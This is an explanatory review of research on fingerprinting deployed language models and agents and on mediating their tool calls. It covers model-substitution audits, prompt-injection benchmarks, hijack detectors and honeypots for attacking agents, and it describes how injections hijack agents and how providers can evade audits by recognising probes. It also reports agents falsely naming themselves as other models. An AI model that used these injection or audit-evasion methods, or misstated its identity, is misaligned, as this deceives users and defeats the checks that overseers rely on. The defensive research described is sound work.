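# Behaviour fingerprinting and runtime access mediation for deployed AI models

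## What are behaviour fingerprinting and runtime access mediation?

Behaviour fingerprinting and runtime access mediation are two ways of supervising AI systems already in use. Fingerprinting identifies a model, an agent or a user from patterns in its behaviour. Mediation checks each action an AI system proposes and allows, changes or blocks it before it takes effect. Both became urgent once companies began connecting language models to email accounts, databases and payment systems, where a mistake or deception has effects outside the chat window.

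### One agent, two questions

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of an office assistant that must write a report from approved records, get it reviewed and send it to one recipient. The assistant is built around a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and a list of tools. To read the records, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as "read file", with the file's name filled in. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces another tool call, and the loop continues until the report has been sent. A language model that acts on other systems in this way is called an agent.

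The harness also shapes behaviour, so an outside observer sees the combined effect of model and harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model receives them, some cut off slow commands, and some run several tool calls at once (Pasquini, Reworr et al., *Say Shibboleth*, 2026).

Now suppose an outsider has planted a sentence in one of the records that tells the agent to email the whole archive somewhere else. This is a prompt injection. It can work because language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues noted in *AgentDojo* (2024). A fingerprint estimates the probability that whatever is making these tool calls still behaves like the assistant the office installed. A mediator has to decide whether to allow this particular email before it is sent. A fingerprint, by contrast, can build up over hundreds of actions, and an analyst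 can revise the conclusion later.

### What a fingerprint is

A behaviour fingerprint is a compact description of observed behaviour, used to recognise the source of that behaviour or notice a change in it. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprinting, which relies on characteristics a model already has, from watermarking, in which someone deliberately embeds a signal in a model, its training data or its output. Fingerprinting therefore needs no advance cooperation from whoever built or runs the system. However, it is less certain, because there is no embedded key to check and the conclusion is a judgement of similarity. That judgement can falsely match an unrelated model, or miss the right one if it has changed since the reference sample was taken, for instance through further training.

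Good fingerprints come from behaviour that differs between candidate models but stays consistent within each one. To build *LLMmap*, a tool for identifying models, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different model versions answer very differently, but that any single version answers much the same way under varying instructions and random settings. The tool's closed-set form picks one of 42 known model versions, even if the model being tested is not among them. Its open-set form turns the answers into a signature and compares it with a library that can grow, so it can also return "none of these".

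Fingerprinting is active when the investigator chooses the questions, as with LLMmap, and passive when the investigator sees only outputs to questions that other people chose. *Say Shibboleth* adds the term "blind" for cases where the investigator can't see the outputs either, only the effects of an agent's tool calls on an outside system.

### Four uses, four adversaries

The oldest of the four uses is checking which model a service runs, where the adversary is the seller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a customer's software sends its requests), 45.83% failed a fingerprint check, and another 12.5% differed substantially from the official model. The team treated a match with another model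 as evidence of substitution, but not proof. Sellers are harder to catch if they send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, as in the case *API-TAIL* (2026) models, because this saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. In LLMmap, the fingerprinter is instead the attacker, who wants to know which model an application runs in order to tailor an attack to it.

When someone uses an AI agent to attack a computer system, the system's owner has a different problem and wants to know which model and harness the attacker is using. In one campaign, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, Unit 42, could identify both only because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed. Pasquini and colleagues assume the defender has no such files. Their defender sees the requests that reach the target and the commands that run on it, but not the agent's conversation,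 so the fingerprinting is both passive and blind. The attacker may also have told the agent to give a false name. A defender who can still identify the model and harness can track that combination across attacks and test defences against the software that attackers use.

Model providers use fingerprinting in a third way, to connect accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. They wanted the exchanges for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Such an adversary is well funded and can replace each banned account with a new one. The provider fingerprints the whole operation, because a single prompt may look harmless even if tens of thousands of variations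 on it, spread over hundreds of accounts, do not. Anthropic has built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find such patterns, but to identify the laboratories it relied on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on what industry partners had seen.

The last use is monitoring one's own agent. The operator already knows which model and harness are running and wants to notice when their behaviour departs from a baseline, a record of how the system normally acts. The adversary is whoever wrote the planted text and may never touch the agent directly. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests, among other things, describing agent runs by ten behavioural features, including run length, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write or change something. In the office example, if the agent normally reads six files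 and sends one message, a run that read six hundred would stand out. A legitimate run might also stand out at the end of the financial year or after the provider has updated the model.

### Where mediation comes from

Joos and Pradel (2026) built *AgentBouncer*, a mediator for programming agents. They define mediating an operation as intercepting and evaluating it before the operating system executes it, so that a refused operation never happens. They show why this timing matters with a malicious tool that does its advertised job but also silently deletes a system file. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that watched events as they occurred, correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file had been deleted.

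The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to put users with different security clearances on the same computer and worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of what that user may do. The list works like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism.

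- It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the checker.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

These requirements were hard to meet even then. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The confinement lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

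Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) drew eight design principles from such experience, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. Least privilege limits the damage when complete mediation fails. An office agent that can read only the approved records and write to only one address can leak little, even if an injection succeeds and the mediator misses it.

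Agents make both principles harder to apply. An ordinary program follows paths its developers wrote, whereas an agent works out its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang point out that the office assistant could process the records locally or pass them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party and needs a permission that the first does not. Nobody can state the least privilege for the task until the plan is known. Complete mediation is harder because one tool call can affect several other systems. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, respond by deciding authorisation separately for each tool call. They argue that the system should check each time whether the right person authorised this specific action for this task, because a valid password or access token does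 not prove that. The place where the mediator intercepts the call is called the enforcement point. Designs vary a great deal in how much of an agent's activity passes through such points and in what rules the mediator applies there.

Many current designs also make Anderson's third requirement hard to meet. When its fixed rules do not cover an operation, AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge how necessary and how safe the operation is, and nobody knows how to test a large language model completely. Joos and Pradel accept this limitation because programming tasks are so varied that fixed rules written in advance tend to be too loose, too tight or both. AgentBouncer also stores its decisions for reuse during a run to save work. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be suspicious of this practice, since authority may change after the check.

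### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Both are needed to judge a defence, since an agent that refuses everything blocks every attack but completes no tasks. On 340 attacks against a programming agent, Joos and Pradel cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, while task success in runs without attacks stayed about the same (72.94%, against 71.47% for the unprotected agent). One competing defence matched the low attack success rate, but its task success was almost 72 percentage points lower, at about 1%.

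The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of normal and hijacked agent runs, includes a deliberately crude detector that looks at surface features such as suspicious keywords. It flags 88% of full hijacks and 63 of 600 benign runs, a false positive rate of 10.5%. That may sound tolerable. But suppose that one run in a thousand is a full hijack and the rest are benign. The detector will then raise about 105 false alarms for every hijack it has a chance to catch, and the probability that a flagged run is really a hijack is below 1%. (The same detector flags only 8.2% of partial hijacks, fewer than it flags among benign runs.)

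For prompt injection, researchers often take these measurements on AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues. It places an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency or a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks, which produced 629 security cases when paired with the injection tasks in the same setting; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. The attack text is placed where the agent would normally encounter outside text, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary program code checks the simulated world to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. The designers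 avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The benchmark reports the attack success rate and the agent's task success with and without attacks.

A mediator fits easily into this set-up. *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, places a guard model just before tool execution and records both the attack success rate and task success. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guard that blocks them all will leave some tasks unfinished.

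A low attack success rate on a benchmark applies only to the attacks in that benchmark. An adaptive adversary knows the defence and changes tactics in response, and Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack but is not robust. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and they sometimes count a case as lost if any attack in a set succeeds. This is still a weaker test than a person who studies one defence and keeps trying. Their early tests also bear on how much an attacker gains from fingerprinting the target. With the models of 2024, attacks succeeded in 45.8% of cases when the attacker assumed no particular model, 44.8% when the attacker assumed the right one, and 23.7% when the attacker assumed the wrong one. The LLMmap paper predicts larger gains where the attacker optimises against a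 known model.

Research on fingerprinting and research on mediation have developed separately. Liu and colleagues sort work on fingerprints and watermarks by whether it identifies datasets, models or generated content. Zhou and Zhang's survey divides access control into policies, identity and delegation, enforcement, and information flow. In that setting, identity comes from credentials and digital signatures. A valid credential shows which account is acting, but not whether the agent behind the account is still doing its job. A fingerprint might provide evidence of that, which the emerging industry standards do not. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other, cover authentication and broad categories of permission. No single standard joins fingerprinting and mediation, so an organisation that wants a fingerprint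 to influence a mediator has to design the connection itself.

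## Can a model be identified from its answers?

Often it can, provided the investigator already has samples from the right model and the provider is not trying to disguise it. The basic procedure is much the same in every method. The investigator chooses probes, which are questions to send, and collects the answers. Software turns the answers into numbers and measures how close they lie to stored references from known models. The methods differ in how much text they need and in whether they name a model or only test a claim about it. (An agent also leaves traces in its tool calls, but those need other methods.)

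All of this works through the interface that any customer uses. People who hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, have more evidence to work with. Liu and colleagues distinguish behavioural fingerprints from fingerprints computed from the weights or from the intermediate values inside a running model. Refusal vectors, which are directions in those intermediate values associated with declining a request, also require access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted service cannot use them. Planted watermarks are little help to the customer either, since only someone who knows the owner's secret can check for one.

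### Eight questions, 42 models

For LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues searched about 50 probes for a small set that works well in combination, and ended up with eight. The candidates included questions about the model itself, harmful requests (models word their refusals differently), ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. Simply asking for the model's name is unreliable, because few models give it correctly and some give the name of another company's model. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identifies itself as an OpenAI model. Wrong answers still help, as long as each version keeps giving the same one.

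A ready-made embedding model converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then takes all eight question-and-answer pairs and outputs the name of a version (in the closed-set form) or a signature (in the open-set form). For signatures, the network is trained to give similar ones to two runs of the same model and different ones to runs of different models.

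An application makes a model harder to identify because it wraps the model in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer writes, and sets how random the answers are. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained the network on 75 simulated set-ups per model and tested it on set-ups with new system prompts and settings. The closed-set form was right 95.3% of the time with all eight probes and about 90% of the time with only the first three. The open-set form was right 91% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 81.2% for models that had an entry in the library and had played no part in training the network. The 81.2% figure is the most relevant in practice, since a user will mostly want to add new models without retraining anything. An extra step that decides whether a model is missing from the library was right a little over 82% of the time.

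Later tests of LLMmap found much lower accuracy. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ran it on 12 models behind 18 system prompts, many of them far longer than the ones they borrowed from the LLMmap paper. With references collected under one general prompt, it ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 36.6% of cases. With only 12 candidates, and references collected under the other system prompts, it did so in 57.4%. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for a different task, tracing suspect models to the parent models they came from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 11. The 95.3% figure probably reflects how well the method can work when the reference set-ups resemble the service under test.

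Li and colleagues' own method asks the service a question within its line of business, such as a medical question for a medical assistant, rather than using fixed probes. Each candidate model is then given the first part of the service's answer and continues it, and the software compares the continuation with what the service wrote. The idea is that a long stretch of a model's own text will outweigh the hidden system prompt. The software also compares the service's and candidates' direct answers to the same question and to a follow-up. With one starting question, the method identified the model in 56.0% to 65.7% of cases. Three starting questions (six queries to the service) raised this to 80.6% when there were 27 candidates, at about four cents per service.

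Because the model may not be among the known candidates, Li and colleagues return "none of these" when the gap between the best and second-best candidates is too small. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models, but also more correct identifications.

### One word at a time

Much less text can be enough to identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) relied on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten questions of this kind (numbers, letters, colours, animals, a coin flip) to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each question 30 times in each language. Collecting all 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

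The fingerprint records how often each answer came up for each of the 40 combinations of question and language. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set of frequencies lies from the average of the two. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between two different models.

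An auditor then picks a cut-off and accepts a service's claim if the distance falls below it. Raising the cut-off rejects fewer honest services but accepts more impostors. At the cut-off where these two error rates are equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight combinations, which take about 120 queries. These rates aren't directly comparable with LLMmap's 95.3%, because checking one claimed identity is a different task from choosing among 42. The fingerprints are less reliable for tracing a model's origin. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right model family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

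These figures have two limitations. First, the method needs an immediate one-word answer, so Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering and some flagship services that seemed to do so without showing it. Second, the 7.3% comes from splitting a single collection in half. When the reference and test samples came from different providers of the same model, the probability that a matching pair lay closer together than a mismatched pair fell from 97.1% to 88.0%.

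### Are two services running the same model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do without a list of candidates. Their auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same source. This requires a similarity score, *k*, for any two answers to the same prompt. The best of those they tried is simple: go through the two answers position by position and count the places where they agree. The distance between the reference and the service is then

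$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

where *r* and *r′* are two answers from the reference, *s* and *s′* are two answers from the service, and 𝔼 stands for the average. (MMD is short for maximum mean discrepancy.) If both run the same model in the same way, a reference answer resembles a service answer as much as it resembles another reference answer, and the terms cancel. Sampling noise means the measured distance is never exactly zero. One way to allow for this is to shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and see how often the shuffled piles lie as far apart as the real ones.

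Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered. They had quantised some, storing the weights at lower precision to make the models cheaper to run, and watermarked others. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with 250 queries (ten answers to each of 25 prompts) and the false positive rate set at 5%. It did better when one model was completely swapped for another, detecting every swap except some within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

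The test reacts to any change in the distribution of answers, so a service that fails might be running a different model, or the right model at lower precision or with different sampling settings. LLMmap, by contrast, names a model but can miss changes that leave the wording of eight answers much the same.

### How many queries does it take?

Suppose that the genuine model gives a certain answer to a probe with probability 0.6, and a cheaper substitute gives it with probability 0.3. Each time the answer appears, the odds in favour of the genuine model double (0.6/0.3). Each time it fails to appear, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Evidence from separate queries adds up if we take logarithms, so when the service really is genuine the average gain per query is

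$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.19$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. An auditor who starts at even odds and wants to reach 99 to 1 needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence, which takes about 24 queries on average. Roughly half of all audits would still fall short after exactly 24 queries, so it makes sense to continue until the evidence reaches the target.

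Suppose the provider sends only 10% of requests to the substitute, as in the partial substitution that *API-TAIL* models. The answer then appears with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. Each query yields less than 0.002 nats of evidence for distinguishing 0.57 from 0.6, so reaching the same 99-to-1 odds takes about 2,500 queries. The provider saves money on only a tenth of its traffic, but detection takes about a hundred times as many queries, because the gap between the two rates is ten times smaller and the evidence per query shrinks roughly with the square of the gap.

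If the substitute always answered a probe in a way the genuine model never does, 22 queries would be enough for a 90% chance of catching the 10% scheme at least once. Real probes rarely separate the two models so completely, and the auditor has to know both models' answer rates in advance. Both calculations also assume that the provider routes requests at random and treats probes like any other request.

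### What audits have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models that Meta had published openly. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed both from those of Meta's weights at full precision and from those of the same weights at the commonly used half precision. Eleven failed. Some of the differences were large. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. The audit shows that customers often weren't getting the published model's behaviour, but it can't show how many of the 11 endpoints ran a different model.

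Zhang and colleagues looked for model substitution. They found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 research papers, and between September and December 2025 they audited three of them, testing eight models at each. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed the LLMmap fingerprint check. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At two resellers, answers to requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled those of its non-reasoning model.

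To check how reliable these results were, the team built six endpoints, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. Equality testing wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 4.67% of trials and missed the substitutes in 18.67%. At a false positive rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. However, the team tested only six endpoints, and real resellers may add system prompts or other layers that these lacked.

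The identity of the substitutes is less certain. At two resellers, GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion parameters. Yet those endpoints scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, which is hard to believe of a model that small. The match was also poor: the two endpoints lay at distances of about 21 and 24 from GLM-4-9B, while the official GPT-5 lay about 13 from its own reference. LLMmap may have returned the nearest entry in its library even though none was close. The evidence that these endpoints did not answer like GPT-5 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GLM-4-9B replaced it.

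A model can also pass the identity check and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but through them it answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing benchmark correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. They recommend running ordinary benchmarks alongside the identity checks.

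Bruckner's survey found that Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as a proprietary model, lay at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent. The survey also compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. Ten pairs exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models, which means they differed more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. The survey overstates this result when it says the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. One pair, two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B, was well above the cut-off, at a distance of 0.716.

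### Servers, updates and further training

Some of this variation comes from ordinary maintenance. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a software audit can specify exactly which file it examined, whereas a public model name refers to whatever the provider is running at the time, including the weights, system prompts, safety filters, serving software and hardware. For example, an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

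Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 to see how often the configuration behind each name changed. They recorded the label OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Across 69,600 responses, each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and no single label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was true even of names that include a fixed date, which many researchers treat as frozen versions.

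Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that this much variation would defeat fingerprints that treat the distribution of outputs as a direct stand-in for the model. They counted labels but did not measure how much the answers changed, so their data don't quite support that conclusion. In Bruckner's comparison across providers, the fingerprints became less accurate but still worked fairly well. The labels do show that an auditor needs repeated reference samples, taken at different times, to learn how much a single honest service varies.

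The token counts that a service usually reports have similar problems. Different model families split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) differently, so the number of tokens in a request can help identify the model. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found this signal useful but warns that the count also includes hidden system prompts and formatting, so two services running the same model may report different totals.

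Further training can hide a model's origin. In Bruckner's data, an Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 lay closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Li and colleagues had more success, tracing fine-tuned models to their source in 8 of 12 trials, but the trials covered only two models, each at six randomness settings. Equality tests, however, are very sensitive to further training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code for a single pass through a small dataset, and their test detected the difference more than half the time on passages from Wikipedia. That sensitivity is useful for checking that a service has stayed the same, but tracing stolen models requires a fingerprint that survives further training.

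### Providers who hide the switch

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that outside fingerprinting is good at detecting unintended change but much worse at proving a model's identity when the provider has a motive to cheat. The provider sees every query. If it can recognise the probes, it can send them to the genuine model, or adjust the new system until its answers to those probes match the old ones. The auditor then learns from a pass only that the probes received the expected answers. An honest provider making a routine update has no reason to do this, so fingerprinting should eventually detect the change. Ristea and Mavroudis also cite Cai and colleagues, who concluded that software-only checks are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

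Bruckner is more optimistic, and argues that requests for a random colour or city are everyday questions that can be reworded endlessly. A provider would have to match the genuine model's answers to all of them, and by then it might as well run the genuine model. Bruckner did not test reworded questions or a provider that tries to evade detection. The argument also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the probes. Any one question may look innocent, but a hundred requests for one-word answers from one account form a pattern that a provider could look for.

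Some probes are already easy to spot. Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight probes through two standard safety filters. One filter flagged three probes and the other flagged four, but neither flagged any of the 48 questions they had written to suit each service. On a separate check for off-topic questions, 133 of 144 LLMmap cases failed, compared with 3 of 54 for their own questions.

Pasquini and colleagues tested deliberate disguise by having a defender who knew LLMmap's probes alter the answers to two of the most revealing types of question. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but accuracy returned to a level comparable to the original when the investigator switched to other types of question. Ordinary prompts drawn at random from a public collection also identified models with high accuracy, though they took more queries. These results favour the investigator, but the test covered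 only one fairly simple disguise and 42 known models. A substitute that the provider had trained to imitate the genuine model would be harder to detect.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probes into a public set, which lets anyone repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If a service passes the public probes but its answers to the private ones shift, it has probably adapted to the test. The private probes would have to be spread over different accounts, locations and patterns of use to blend in with normal traffic.

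Attestation gives stronger proof than comparing answers. Secure hardware signs each response together with a record of the exact model and software that produced it, so a change in the configuration changes the record even when the answers look similar. But the provider has to install the hardware and set it up honestly, and a reseller that profits from swapping models has no reason to do so.

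## Can an agent be identified from its actions?

An agent is harder to identify than a chat service because the observer often can't read its answers. The observer may instead see requests to a server under attack, clicks in an online shop, or proposed changes to a code repository. Researchers have still identified the model behind an agent, from among 7 to 25 known models, in about three-quarters to nearly all cases. Many of these figures come from tests where the observer had already recorded the same models using the same harness. In one study, accuracy fell to chance when the harness was new.

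### What the observer controls and sees

How hard it is to identify an agent depends on whether the observer chooses the agent's input and how much of its output the observer sees. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the easiest case, in which the observer runs a coding agent on their own computer, sets its tasks and records every message, tool call and file change. An online shop is in the hardest position, because it neither sets the task nor sees any of the model's text. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a website writes the questions but receives only the options the agent picks.

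*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini et al.) slightly overstates how passive its setting is, because the defender builds the server under attack and so decides what the agent has to type to make progress.

The harness also makes identification harder, because it limits which actions the model can take and when. Some researchers therefore identify the whole agent product instead of the model inside it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares web agents by their encrypted connections, web requests and browser behaviour. Its three open-source agents all ran on the same model. *FP-Agent* (2026) covers seven browsing agents and a group of human users. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the humans and from one another, but technical details of the browser helped little when several agents shared them. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) uses 41 features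 to analyse 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents. A site owner who recognises the product may still not know which model it uses, since many agents can run on several models.

### Decoys that require paperwork

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that a defender sets up to attract attackers. Earlier honeypots for AI agents used prompt injection to make an attacking agent reveal itself. Pasquini and colleagues instead require the agent to provide informative input before it can proceed. One decoy is a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for a set of substations. The agent has to state which model it runs on to open a session, then write an operator-log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note to get the keys. Many companies require written justifications like these, so the request looks ordinary.

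Each point where the attacker supplies input is a "gate". A gate is useful if different attackers fill it in differently, which the team expresses as its discriminative power:

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\right]$$

Here *c* and *c′* are two different configurations, each a model plus a harness, and *g*(*A*<sub>*c*</sub>) is the distribution of inputs that configuration *c* supplies at gate *g*. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible input. The 𝔼 averages this distance over all pairs of configurations.

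For example, suppose one configuration tries the username "admin" in 80% of runs and "root" in 20%, while another tries them in 30% and 70%. Both differences are 0.5, so the total variation (TV) distance is 0.5. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one login attempt can name the right configuration 75% of the time. In general the figure is (1 + TV)/2, so it ranges from 50% at a distance of 0, which is no better than guessing, to 100% at a distance of 1.

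Nobody can calculate δ directly for free text, so the team estimated it by experiment. A language model designed each decoy, other agents attacked it, and a judge model tried to sort the resulting records by attacker. The system then asked the attacking agents whether they had thought the server was a honeypot, and another agent used their replies to revise the design.

### Names and writing style

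Agents often give false names without being told to. They gave at least one in 32% of runs, most often the name of a retired model. On the substation decoy, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discard placeholders and commonly borrowed names, then take the first valid name that remains. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

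That is much better than asking a model directly. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models for their exact identity ten times each, and only 8% of the answers were correct. Part of the difference probably comes from the decoys, which reject obviously false names and make the agent try again. Harnesses may also put the model's name in instructions or settings where the agent can find it, in which case an attacker could remove the name.

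The second source of evidence is the agent's writing. The software splits each text into character n-grams, here sequences of two to five characters within a word. It gives less weight to sequences that appear in most texts, then averages over everything the agent wrote during the attack. Each known model has a template, the same kind of average from a few recorded attacks. After subtracting the overall average of the known models, the software picks the template closest in direction to the agent's average (the highest cosine similarity). Adding a new model takes only a few more recorded attacks and no retraining. More complicated classifiers, including ones based on neural embeddings, did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

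Writing style alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of runs. Chance would be about 7% with 15 candidates, so style is evidence of a model's identity, but not enough to rely on. Its accuracy also varied between models, at 81% for Grok-4.6 but only 21% for GLM-5.3. The headline accuracy of 90% to 92% comes from using the declared name when there is a valid one and style otherwise. Names alone were right 88% and 90% of the time on the same two decoys, so style added only 2 or 3 percentage points.

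The combined result held up when the team left one harness or one type of attack out of the reference data. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a declared name can be read without reference data. Style alone lost up to 9 points on an unfamiliar task and up to 4 on an unfamiliar harness.

Unlike style, names can reveal a model nobody has recorded. In a small deployment on real systems, a decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Neither was in the test set, so the identification presumably came from what the agent declared.

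The decoys also worked better than prompt injection. Across five models, agents entered the right name in the required field in 14 of 15 runs, but gave it in none of the 30 runs that used a standard injection to request the same information. Every agent that encountered the injection recognised it during the attack, and many concluded that the server was a trap.

### Recognising the harness

Harnesses influence what an agent writes less than models do, so Pasquini and colleagues look for differences in how harnesses handle tool calls. They built a decoy that looks like a system for updating remote computers and contains three probes.

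The first is a log containing three passwords or access tokens in different formats. Some harnesses mask certain formats before the model sees them, so the defender can learn about the harness from which credential the agent later uses and whether it arrives complete or shortened. The second is a request that the server leaves unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses cut the connection at their time limit, while others leave the command running and let the model work on something else. The third requires the agent to check several machines, and the server records whether the checks overlap or arrive one after another.

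Each result rules out some harnesses, and the defender keeps those consistent with every result. The team wrote the rules in advance from the source code of about twenty harnesses, then tested them on four: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. The rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. The evidence was decisive in 44% of runs, and the identification was correct in all of them. Most of the other correct identifications relied on weaker evidence, such as a time limit, that the model could have produced instead of the harness. Three of the six misses came from such weaker evidence, and the other three came from sessions with only four to six requests.

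The test ran Claude Code and Claude Opus 5 only with each other, so the results for that pair can't fully separate the model from the harness. The probes measure default behaviour, which may change whenever a developer releases a new version.

### Commands, clicks and code edits

Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) developed Trace, which identifies attacking agents from the shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) they run on a honeypot. In a test with seven models, it named the right model family in 98% of sessions. However, Pasquini and colleagues point out that the test included only one model per family and one attack scenario with no variations. The 98% may partly reflect how each model tackled that scenario.

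Browsing leaves less text to work with. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. They summarised each session as 41 numbers and trained a classifier to name the model. The average F1 score over the 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it finds. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is for the easiest model to identify on one task.

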